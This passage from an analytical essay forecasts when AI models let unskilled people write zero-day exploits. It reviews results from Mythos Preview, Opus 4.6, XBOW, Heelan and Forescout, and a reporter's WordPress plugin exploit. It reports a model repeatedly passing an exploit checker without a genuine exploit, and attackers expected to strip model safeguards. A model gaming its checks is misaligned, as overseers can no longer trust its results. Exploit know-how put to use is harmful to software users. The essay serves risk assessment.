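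| Assumption | Term affected | If it is wrong, the date moves |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit writing keeps lagging behind flaw finding | F | Earlier |
| AI progress is steady | F, S and A | Earlier if progress speeds up, later if it slows |
| Experts must build the harness | S | Earlier |
| Restrictions on the best models hold | A | Earlier |
| The target is hardened software | F | Earlier for little-examined software |
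| Software does not become much safer | F | Later |

Most of the estimate's assumptions, if wrong, would make the date earlier. A forecaster who thought each assumption likely, but not certain, should therefore have extended the range further towards early dates than late ones.

The lag in exploit writing accounts for much of F. If models had learned to write exploits within six months, the total would have been two to three years with the same S and A. The lag shrank abruptly in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

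Steady progress was a mainstream assumption in mid-2025. In a pilot survey that August, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. But the estimated date can move a lot even if progress doesn't triple in speed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks, found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With an 89-day doubling time, AI would reach the 40-hour exploit about 16 months after March 2025 and the 200-hour exploit about 22 months after.

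Estimates of the doubling time for hacking tasks have shortened as well. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cut from eight months to 4.7. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study in which the doubling time was 9.8 months measured from 2019 but 5.7 months measured from 2024. Growth also might not be exponential. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of growth curve to METR's results and finds that all four match the past equally well but give different forecasts.

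By the spring of 2025, the need for an expert-built harness was already doubtful, at least for some problems. In one of Petrov and Volkov's two contests, a team that had worked on its harness for about 500 hours solved 19 of 20 challenges. So did Claude Code, an off-the-shelf coding agent that the organisers had only prompted for such contests. In the other contest, the team solved 20 of 62 challenges and Claude Code solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges in that contest involved external machines, which the organisers had not set Claude Code up to handle.

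Evidence about novices suggested a longer S. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes experiments in which novices struggled with the harder hacking challenges, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. With newer AI agents, people with no security expertise can solve all of them.

Respondents to the GovAI survey thought that refusals and similar protections would mainly hinder hobbyists and individual professionals, because more sophisticated attackers could get past them. Many also worried that such attackers would steal a model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits as a service. If they sold access to the model instead, A could shrink to almost nothing.

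The choice of target can matter more than every other assumption. If an expert needs one eight-hour day to find and exploit a flaw in a little-examined plugin, a one-hour horizon must double three times to cover that work. That takes 21 months at the slow rate and 12 at the fast one, so the part of a Level 2 forecast that covers the frontier model would end between March and December 2026. A forecaster who gave three to five years for "a zero-day exploit" of any kind would have been forecasting Level 3.

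Unlike the other changes, safer software could only push the date back. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, leaving attackers with the harder ones. If the work needed for a 40-hour exploit doubled every 28 months while models' horizons doubled every seven, the wait would grow from 37 months to 50. If the work doubled as fast as the horizons, models would never catch up. Several respondents to the GovAI survey doubted that defenders could move so quickly. They thought a four-month head start with an unrestricted model might be too short because there could be too many flaws to patch.

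## How well models find and exploit unknown flaws in expert hands

F, the first term in the estimate, is the time until a frontier model can produce the exploit for an expert. In mid-2025, a forecaster might have put it at 1.5 to 2.5 years for a Level 3 exploit, or between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. But experts got Level 3 exploits from a restricted model by April 2026 and from a publicly available one by July. The experts' contributions varied a lot, and some of the best-known results involve flaws that the software's maker already knew about.

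### How an agent looks for flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses an agent, a model that can use tools and choose its own next step, to look for flaws. The agent gets a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection. It reads the code, guesses where something could go wrong and runs the program to test the guess. If nothing goes wrong, it revises or drops the guess. At the end, it reports either that it found no flaw or that it found one, with a demonstration that triggers it.

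Large projects have thousands of files, so Carlini and colleagues ran many agents in parallel, each starting on a different file so that they wouldn't keep finding the same flaw. The model rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, and the agents began with the highest-rated files. A final agent reviewed the reports and discarded real but trivial flaws. Outside specialists checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

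False alarms are easy to remove when another program can detect a real flaw. Operating systems and browsers consist largely of code in languages that let a program read or write the wrong part of its memory, and a standard tool halts the program whenever this happens. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6, and every one described a real bug. But *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that some of those bugs had no bearing on security, and the tool cannot separate them from the bugs that did.

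The tool also doesn't help with mistakes like the one on the library's website, where members could read each other's loans. Nothing crashes there, because the program does exactly what its code tells it to. Carlini and colleagues found many flaws of this sort with Mythos Preview, including ways to skip a login, but could not confirm them nearly as reliably. Websites and plugins have many such flaws, so at Levels 1 and 2 someone may still need to judge whether a report is right.

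Running the program is the main difference from how people used chatbots in 2025. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* recounts that people typically asked for a list of bugs in a file and got a confident report that nobody had tested. Most of these reports were wrong, and they swamped the programmes through which companies pay outsiders to find flaws.

Older tools called fuzzers feed a program huge amounts of random data until something breaks. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.6 instead reads code much as a human researcher would, and may look at a past fix to see whether the same mistake survives elsewhere. According to Anthropic, it found a flaw in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, by reading the record of past changes after fuzzing and ordinary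 analysis had turned up nothing.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, security researcher Sean Heelan (2026) argues that spending more on computing can replace hiring more hackers when an agent can explore possible solutions without human help and check them quickly and accurately. Writing exploits meets both conditions, since an attacker can check an exploit by seeing whether it lets them do something forbidden. They can also do all of the work on a private copy of the software, where failure has no consequences. Moving around inside a victim's network is different because one wrong step can get the attacker thrown out, and Heelan thinks his experiments are less informative about that.

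Agents also change which software gets examined. According to *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, the scarcity of expert attention has protected a lot of software. Elite researchers would spend weeks studying how fonts work to get into a browser, but hardly any would do that to get into a printer, whereas a model can examine both.

### Why exploits came later

An attacker who can crash a program still has to gain control of it. With a memory flaw, this generally means finding where the program stores its code and data, reading and changing what is there, and then making the program run instructions the attacker chooses. Modern defences hinder this by shuffling the memory layout, blocking instructions from running in unexpected places, and confining whatever the attacker takes over to a sandbox. One flaw often provides only one of the abilities an attacker needs, so professionals chain several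 flaws together.

Many real flaws do not yield a working exploit. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, which handles video for nearly every major online service. Reviewers and fuzzers had missed it since 2010, but it lets an attacker alter only a few bytes, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, but failed to produce a working exploit for it.

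An agent also gets less feedback while it writes an exploit. It may have to do many things correctly before it gains any control that a pass-or-fail test would detect. ExploitBench, a test by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, therefore divides the work into 16 abilities and scores each one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested could trigger the flaws it was given, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards controlling the program.

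### From one flaw to hundreds

In November 2024 Google announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into many other programs. Google's researchers had started the agent from recent changes to the code. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. This was a single find by some of the best-resourced researchers in the field, and Google presented it as a first.

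By June 2025, XBOW, a company that builds hacking agents, ranked first on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. That month XBOW described a previously unknown flaw it had found in Akamai CloudTest, a program for testing how websites cope with heavy traffic. XBOW's staff reviewed reports before submitting them. The leaderboard adds up accepted reports, so an agent that runs continuously can climb it by making many moderately difficult finds. The ranking was good evidence for Level 1, and for Level 2 where the agent had shown that its attack worked.

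Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source software. Anthropic's team supplied debuggers, fuzzers and other analysis tools but no specialist instructions, and either a team member or an outside researcher confirmed each flaw. Some were in small, specialised programs, such as one that handles GIF images and another that reads smart cards. Confirmed flaws in such software are Level 1, and experts could now use a model to find them in bulk. Without being asked, the model also wrote a demonstration that the flaw in the GIF program was real.

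### The Firefox comparison

Anthropic tested AI's ability to find and exploit flaws in Firefox, a much harder target than most open-source software. Over two weeks, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, the first after twenty minutes. Mozilla, which has since fixed them, rated 14 as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had reported. To pass, an exploit had to read a secret file on the test computer and copy its contents to another file, which a script in this program should never be able to do. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026), by Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, describes about 350 attempts, with varied hints about which code to look at. The team had to tighten the automatic checker several times because the model kept finding ways to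 pass without a genuine exploit.

Two attempts succeeded, and the whole test cost about $4,000, or $2,000 per exploit. Ben Asher and colleagues put the cost of finding a flaw at about a tenth of the cost of exploiting one. Five other Claude models failed completely. The two successful exploits were crude and worked against a stripped-down copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine (the part that runs scripts from web pages), without the browser's sandbox, which would have contained them. At least one of the flaws may have been unusually easy to exploit, since it did not have to be combined with others.

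A month later Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced a working exploit 181 times. In 29 more attempts it could set values the processor was using but did not complete the attack. If Mythos Preview also had about 350 attempts, the success rate rose from roughly 0.6% to 52%.

The two runs make a fair comparison between the models, but they overstate what either could do to a real Firefox user. The 181 successes are individual attempts, which cover at most a few dozen different flaws. The sandbox was still missing. Mozilla also knew about every flaw and had patched them all by Firefox 148, so these were strictly n-day exploits. The result is below Level 3 on two counts, but it showed that the gap between finding and exploiting flaws had nearly closed.

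Another of Anthropic's tests avoids the n-day problem. The company regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause, from an ordinary crash (tier 1) to full control of the program (tier 5). Each model got one run on each of roughly 7,000 starting points. Opus 4.6 got no higher than tier 3, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten separate, fully patched programs. Ten out of 7,000 is a low rate, but the runs are automatic, and an attacker who would accept any target needs only one success.

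### Exploits for flaws the maker already knew

N-day tests help isolate exploit writing because the patch already shows roughly where the flaw is. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave six Claude models the patches for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 in the Windows kernel. The Windows flaws became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised solutions.

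| Model | Firefox: crashes (of 18) | Firefox: exploits | Windows: crashes (of 21) | Windows: exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

The two models performed similarly at causing crashes. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's advantage was in going from a crash to control, and it was the only model to do so on Windows. Its 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in total, and its eight exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the slowest took about 5.7 hours.

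Anthropic's experts supplied a great deal for the Windows test, including a comparison of the code before and after the patch, a reconstruction of the source code and a machine set up to crash visibly. Free tools produced much of this automatically. The exploits were also limited. They give an ordinary account on a Windows computer full control of it, so an attacker without access to the computer would need another exploit first.

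Success depended heavily on the flaw, much as GPT-5's success on METR's software tasks depended on the task. In a separate test, Mythos Preview made 50 attempts at each of 18 Firefox flaws and triggered seven of the flaws every time.

Results on academic benchmarks are similar. ExploitBench contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and leaves V8's inner sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of them. No other model did so on any flaw in the standard set-up, though one succeeded on two with a private harness. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's makers, who checked them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports that Mythos Preview did markedly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a direct comparison.

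ExploitGym is larger, with 898 patched flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. In the main runs, which had several defences turned off and allowed two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 when exploits of other flaws are counted.

Two results from the security firm Hacktron show how much expert time newer models save on n-days. In the spring Mohan Pedhapati, its chief technology officer, used Claude Opus to attack an outdated copy of the software behind Chrome. This took about 20 hours of hands-on guidance over a week and cost $2,283, according to VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*. Three months later the firm tried GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on a recent Chrome. The model completed an exploit for the part of the browser that displays web pages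 "with limited nudges", according to Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. The targets differed, but the newer one was no easier and the expert did much less.

### Exploits for unknown flaws

In January 2026 Heelan built agents on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and asked them to exploit an unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. One of his agents, running Opus 4.5, had found the flaw. He set six scenarios with different goals and combinations of modern defences, and ran each agent ten times per scenario. Between them the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

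Most solutions took under an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 a little over three hours and cost about $50, or roughly $150 counting the other agents running in parallel. Heelan supplied the flaw, the test environment and the automatic checker, but did not help with the exploits. This was Level 2 because QuickJS has at most about a tenth as much code as a major browser's JavaScript engine. Heelan thought it almost certain that the same models could produce working exploits for a huge number of routers and cameras within a week.

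Opus 4.5 succeeded here in January but failed completely on Firefox in March. The choice of target probably explains most of the difference. Firefox's JavaScript engine is far more complicated, and Heelan warned against assuming that his results would carry over to it.

Three months after Heelan's experiment, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major browser. Outsiders can inspect few of these results because the software's makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws by then. The best documented is a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. The model found this flaw and wrote the exploit without human help after the initial request.

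That exploit gives anyone on the internet complete control of a FreeBSD machine running a certain file-sharing service. It requires no action by the victim, runs code remotely and provides the highest privileges, so it meets three of the four conditions for Level 4. Probably far fewer than 10 million systems run the service, so the exploit remains at Level 3. The find was lucky, because several standard protections happened not to cover that code. An outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so the newer model mainly removed the need for that guidance.

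Mythos Preview found flaws in browsers and built the first stages of the attacks by itself. Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more serious. One of them is a web page that gives the attacker control over the core of the visitor's operating system. On Linux, the model wrote nearly a dozen exploits that chain two to four flaws, but all of them require the attacker to already have an account on the machine. In several thousand scans, it found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it did not manage to exploit any of them.

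Searches like these cost more than their successful runs alone. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash the machine but not control it. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the whole search took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen lesser findings.

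Until the July exploit for WordPress core, Level 3 had been demonstrated only with a restricted model. The security firm Searchlight Cyber produced that exploit with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a public model. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the team adapted instructions written for a mathematics problem and allowed up to four agents to work on the source code. The agents found a flaw in how WordPress communicates with its database and developed it into an attack that can run any code on the server. The researchers made a small contribution by choosing a good target, knowing what kind of result to ask for and setting a minimum working time. The reported cost of about $25 is for a successful run.

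XBOW's Chrome exploit, built in August, needed much more from its human author. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes a chain of three unknown flaws that passes through both of Chrome's sandboxes and runs code on Windows. The exploit is Level 3 because the victim has to take one action, loading a web page. Google confirmed the flaws and paid its maximum reward of $250,000.

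Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol searched the code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts. XBOW's researchers picked what to attack, gave the agents background information, questioned their findings and worked out how to combine the parts. One of them, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built the winning chain in six days, with about $40,000 of AI usage. But XBOW had been working on the problem since January, and its first complete Chrome chain had taken two months. That experience helped when Google turned out to know about one of the flaws already, because the team had spares ready to replace it.

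| Result | Status of the flaw | What the experts supplied | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 500 flaws (February 2026) | Unknown | Analysis tools, confirmation of each flaw | 1 or above, without exploits |
| Heelan, QuickJS (January 2026) | Unknown | The flaw, test environment, checker | 2 |
| Opus 4.6, Firefox (March 2026) | Known to Mozilla | Crashes, hints, checker, no sandbox | Below 3 |
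| Mythos Preview, Firefox (April 2026) | Patched | Crashes, checker, no sandbox | Below 3 |
| Mythos Preview, FreeBSD (April 2026) | Unknown | Target, harness | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, Windows (June 2026) | Patched | Patch comparison, reconstructed code, test machine | None (n-day) |
| Searchlight Cyber, WordPress core (July 2026) | Unknown | Target, adapted instructions | 3 |
| XBOW, Chrome (August 2026) | Unknown | Targets, context, criticism, assembly | 3 |

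### How far defences still matter

Two of the veteran researchers interviewed for *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* doubted that models would take over so completely. One expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult to build even once flaws were easy to find. The other pointed out that experts never write down many of their techniques, so a model might not be able to learn them.

The objection about unwritten techniques has held up less well. Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for one ExploitBench flaw, while the public exploits for it worked only some of the time. Lee had once privately discussed the plan it used with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Heelan could not find GPT-5.2's solution to his hardest scenario online, though he suspected that some professionals knew it. Neither model invented a new way to defeat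 a defence, but human exploit writers rarely do either.

Defences have held up better. Calif, a security firm that publishes AI-assisted attacks, took over Ladybird, a young browser, within hours. Calif's *MAD Bugs* contrasts this with months of specialist work on a Chrome exploit that still didn't escape the sandbox, and attributes the difference to eighteen years of security engineering. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes the firm's own Chrome exploit chain, which used five flaws and took three months of part-time work with several AI models. People contributed ideas and checked results. XBOW's six days suggest that the defenders' advantage is shrinking, at least against a team that has done such work before.

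So far these defences have mostly determined how much human help a model needs. A model could attack QuickJS or WordPress almost alone, but attacking Chrome still required an expert who could tell a promising idea from a dead end. A low-skill user could not provide that help.

### What the trends measure

AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the estimate requires 80% reliability, stricter than METR's usual 50%, and limits the model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes). Heelan allowed his agents 30 million. Someone willing to spend more on tokens could therefore do better than AISI's trend implies.

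Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond that trend. AISI does not know whether they belong to a new, faster trend or were a one-off jump, and its tests may not be able to show which, because both models scored close to 100% on part of the suite. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks in a broader set of 95 hacking exercises, slightly more than Mythos Preview. The Decoder had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview at expert level, so a difference of a few points between them means little. But Mythos Preview did far better on ExploitBench, so short hacking exercises seem to be a poor guide to how well the strongest models write exploits.

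AISI also simulates attacks on whole networks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version of Mythos completed every simulation. These simulations test whether a model can carry out a long attack on a vulnerable network, so they are better evidence of what it can do after an exploit than of whether it can find zero-days in hardened software.

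The tests are becoming too easy to measure models' progress just as the results begin to matter most. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing frontier models. Some of the best measurements may therefore never become public.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company trained to do better at exploit development and advanced security research. Mythos Preview had no such training. Its skill was a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, so any company that makes similar improvements should expect its models to gain the same skill.

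Task-length trends would have predicted XBOW's result years too late. Dolan-Gavitt says that before AI, a Chrome exploit chain took a team of four around six to nine months, which is roughly 4,000 to 6,000 working hours. Starting from a one-hour horizon in March 2025, reaching that length takes about 12 doublings, which would happen by 2032 if the horizon doubled every seven months, or by 2029 if it doubled every four. XBOW did it after 17 months, probably because an expert kept dividing the job into smaller pieces, so no agent had to complete all of it. Such trends are better at predicting when a model could do the work alone, and a low-skill user would need it to do most of the work alone.

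### A shorter F

Counting from mid-2025, F was about half a year for Level 2, going by Heelan's experiment. For Level 3, it was nine months to a year, depending on whether we count to Mythos Preview or to the WordPress exploit.

If the other two delays stay the same, the total falls from 3–5 years to 2.25–3.5 years, which would move the date to between autumn 2027 and the end of 2028. If the work on ease of use and on access happens at the same time, the date moves to between spring and the end of 2027. The access delay may also need to be shorter because GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, depending on how well its safeguards work. The skill delay may be too long as well, since Anthropic engineers with no security training have obtained working exploits from Mythos Preview overnight.

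F has not clearly ended for Level 4. The FreeBSD exploit probably falls short only because it affects too few systems, and the Chrome chain falls short because the victim must visit a page. Mythos Preview's inability to exploit remote flaws in Linux, which runs on far more than 10 million machines, is the best public evidence that models still could not reach Level 4 in April 2026. But Anthropic was then withholding details of more than 99% of the flaws it had found until the software's makers could patch them, so an elite exploit could have existed without the public knowing.

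## How much skill the user still needs

S, the second term in the estimate, is the delay between an expert getting an exploit from a model and someone without that expertise doing the same. The illustrative estimate set S at six months to a year for Level 3. The actual delay depends on what the experts were contributing, because models have taken over some parts of the work much faster than others.

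### What the expert contributes

An expert working with a model may have to choose a target, set up a private copy to test on, build the harness, recognise false results and make the exploit reliable.

Even companies that call their agents autonomous have kept much of the choice of target for themselves. In June 2025 XBOW's head of security wrote that its agent operated with "no human input". But XBOW had hundreds of thousands of possible targets on HackerOne. According to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, the company had built separate software to pick the most valuable ones, and people had curated the rules on what outsiders may attack.

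Better models have not removed this work for professionals. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) describes how the login-software company searched hundreds of code collections with Mythos and GPT Cyber. Its staff decided what to scan, starting with the code that was most important to protect. They also built four pipelines (fixed sequences of steps for the agents) because each tended to find different types of flaw. They accepted that this would mean duplicate reports, possibly more false alarms, and more sorting afterwards. But Okta wanted to find as many flaws as it could in its own products. Someone who wants a single exploit, and doesn't mind which program it is for, can skip most of this work.

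The target also affects how much the model can do alone. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that models do best on software resembling what they were trained on, such as popular open-source projects and browsers. They are probably weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software, where an attacker would need to know the field. Levels 1 and 2 therefore include targets that differ greatly in how closely they resemble the training data. For example, the software in a hospital pump may get as little scrutiny as a WordPress plugin, but the plugin resembles a lot of public code, while the pump software may resemble almost nothing the model was trained on.

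The difficulty of setting up a test copy also varies. Anyone can install a free plugin on their own website, but testing an attack on a factory controller may require buying the controller.

Building a harness has become much less of an obstacle. The one that Carlini and colleagues used with Mythos Preview to find flaws was mostly Claude Code and a one-paragraph prompt. People can also download more elaborate harnesses that specialists have published.

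Professionals still spend much of their time checking results. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Of the 159 who had used AI for it in the past year, 87% said they still had to intervene, and 75% substantially checked a model's output before acting on it. Asked which problems they met most often, 31% chose unreliable attacks and 27% chose wrong technical judgements, such as mistakes about whether a flaw was real. These testers work on systems that clients depend on, so they have more reason to check than a hobbyist experimenting at home.

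### A reporter's six hours

The best-documented case of a beginner doing all of this is Otto's, from autumn 2026. He had heard an OpenAI security executive describe how AI-generated bug reports were overwhelming open-source projects, and wondered whether he could find a flaw himself. He knew roughly how the industry works from reporting on cybersecurity, but he could not code.

Otto did not want to examine abandoned software, because finding a flaw in it would make nobody safer. He also ruled out Linux, which thousands of researchers already study. Gemini Flash 3.8, one of his two free models, suggested an active, trusted program complex enough to contain an unnoticed mistake. With its help, he settled on WordPress plugins, and the model recommended those that handle files. Otto thought this sensible because criminals had exploited similar products on a large scale. He chose WPIDE, which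 lets a site's administrators manage files and write code from inside WordPress.

He then installed the plugin, opened its code and searched it for a term the model had given him, which he didn't understand. The search returned many unfamiliar files, and he assumed this was what an audit looked like. The model also explained the tokens that WordPress uses to check that a request came from the intended page, and the flaw turned out to be in that check.

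Otto's diary describes this as finding a flaw, which would be Level 1. His technical report, *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (2026), written with help from the model GLM-5.3-Flash, describes a working exploit. On a test installation, a forged request made the server run code Otto had supplied, which created a file as proof. A second forged request 21 minutes later ran the code again. He also ran a negative control, a test that should fail if the explanation is correct.

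The attacker needs no account on the website, but a logged-in administrator must open a web page that the attacker controls. The page then makes the administrator's browser send the website a command. The need for a victim to act would matter only at Level 4. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

It was also left over from an older flaw. On 2 July a vulnerability database had published a weakness of the same type in WPIDE, and the plugin's makers had tried to fix it but protected only one of the plugin's eight administration pages. They evidently did not know the other seven were still exposed, and users had no patch to install, so the gap was a zero-day even on the narrow definition. But it was unusually easy to find, because the public record of the first flaw showed where to look and how an attack would work.

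Otto reported the flaw on 30 October through Patchstack, a company that handles vulnerability reports for WordPress plugins. Patchstack confirmed it within 24 hours, and the developers released a fix on 8 November.

The result therefore reached Level 2, and very little of it depended on Otto's own skill. A model narrowed down the target, the test copy was an ordinary plugin installation, and he could confirm success by looking for a file on the server. The exploit was also reliable because the check was missing on every run. By contrast, an exploit for a memory flaw often has to work with a memory layout that changes whenever the program starts. When it fails, a beginner may be unable to tell whether the idea was wrong or only the details.

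One success is weak evidence of how often beginners succeed. Otto published his story because he found something, and nobody has counted the people who spent six hours with a chatbot and found nothing. He writes that if he can do this, "then thousands of people are discovering that they can do this, too." He offers no evidence for the number, but a patient person with a laptop could do everything he did.

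### Engineers without security training

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues described what may be a more impressive result. They wrote that engineers at Anthropic "with no formal security training" had asked Mythos Preview to find remote code execution vulnerabilities overnight and had "woken up the following morning to a complete, working exploit". If the exploits were for hardened software, S was close to zero at Level 3 for anyone with access to that model.

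Carlini and colleagues' account is too brief to establish this. It leaves out how many engineers tried, how many failed and which programs they attacked. A working exploit for an obscure program would be Level 2. The sentence about the engineers comes just after a list of exploits for browsers and operating systems, so readers could easily assume that the engineers attacked the same targets.

Many people with "no formal security training" are not low-skill users. Engineers at an AI company generally write software for a living. They can install an unfamiliar program, read an error message and notice when an agent has stopped doing anything useful. Some may have taught themselves about security. Otto had none of these advantages, so his case is better evidence about beginners, though he attacked an easier target.

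The engineers also worked alongside some of the best exploit writers. Carlini's team had long experience with memory flaws, its own harness, and outside specialists to check its reports. The engineers may have used none of this. Carlini and colleagues describe harnesses that produce exploits without human intervention as "other cases", which suggests the overnight requests were simpler. But an engineer who got stuck could ask a colleague, unlike an outsider with only the model for help.

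Money also matters because it pays for repeated attempts. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost a little under $20 each. A hobbyist with $1,000 could have paid for about 50 of them, with roughly a one-in-20 chance of including the run that found the most serious flaw. The hobbyist could still have expected one or two of the several dozen lesser findings.

### Experts imitating beginners

Forescout, a security company, has twice tested what an inexperienced attacker could get from publicly available models. Its researchers played the part of an opportunist with some familiarity with the work. Between February and April 2025 they tried more than 50 models, including open-weight models, commercial ones and "underground" services that criminals advertise to each other. In two tasks the model had to find a flaw in about 350 lines of code, and in two it had to write an exploit for a small practice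 program. In 2026 Forescout gave the same four tasks to eight newer models.

| Task | Models that failed in 2025 | Models that failed or refused in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw, first task | 48% | 0 of 8 |
| Finding a flaw, second task | 55% | 0 of 8 |
| Writing an exploit, first task | 66% | 4 of 8 |
| Writing an exploit, second task | 93% | 6 of 8 |

The 2025 and 2026 figures are not a fair measure of progress because the 2025 group included many small and badly made models, while Forescout chose the 2026 models for their strength. Even so, six of eight strong models did not complete the harder exploit. One of the six, OpenAI's GPT 5.3-codex, refused to write either exploit.

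The bigger change was how much the researchers had to do. In 2025 three models produced a working exploit for the hardest tests, but only as assistants to the researchers, who ran the code, interpreted the errors, altered the models' debugging code and steered them away from bad ideas, such as a standard technique that could not work on that target. Forescout observed that models sounded just as confident when they were wrong, which would mislead beginners most. In 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 completed both exploits as agents, from simple requests and with nobody correcting them.

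Some models did worse without a human helper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the harder exploit with a researcher's help in 2025, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed alone in 2026. Forescout suspects that small mistakes caused the failure. In some runs, an agent mistyped a command and abandoned its original plan while trying to fix the error. Someone with modest experience could have steered it back to the plan.

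Forescout then tested the models on a real program, OpenNDS, which many routers and Wi-Fi access points use to show a login page. Its researchers chose an old version whose flaws they knew, removed some of the easier ones, and asked each of the eight models five times for a critical flaw that would let an attacker run code remotely. Only five of the 40 runs found one. Seven reported nothing that qualified, and the other 28 reported flaws that were not real or could not be used as the researchers had asked, so a user who believed every positive report would have been wrong 28 times out of 33.

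Opus 4.6 did much better than the rest, with three correct runs and two false alarms. Kimi K2.5, which had completed both practice exploits, gave a false alarm in all five runs. Forescout says these two models are now accessible to inexperienced attackers, but its results support this much better for Opus 4.6 than for Kimi K2.5.

One of Opus 4.6's correct runs found a previously unknown flaw in OpenNDS that Forescout's own analysts had missed when they examined the program by hand. The flaw was still present in the latest version. It was the first of four zero-days that Forescout found in OpenNDS, and the only one that came from a simple request.

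The other three flaws took more tools to find. Two came from RAPTOR, a free harness that combines Claude Code agents with conventional code-scanning tools. RAPTOR raised 72 alerts and dismissed 66. Forescout's researchers then set up a running copy of OpenNDS and built another agent to test the remaining six, which showed that four were false. They found the third flaw with their own workflow, after adding rules and refining the requests. A beginner could download RAPTOR, but would have had six alerts, only two of them correct, and no agent to test them.

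The researchers could imitate a beginner's request more easily than a beginner's judgement, because they had picked a program they knew contained serious flaws and could compare the answers with their earlier analysis. As Forescout describes them, the four zero-days are also flaws rather than finished exploits. Forescout wrote scripts to trigger some of them and judged that three could let an attacker run code. The simple request therefore produced a Level 1 result for researchers who were able to recognise it.

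### Trials with real novices

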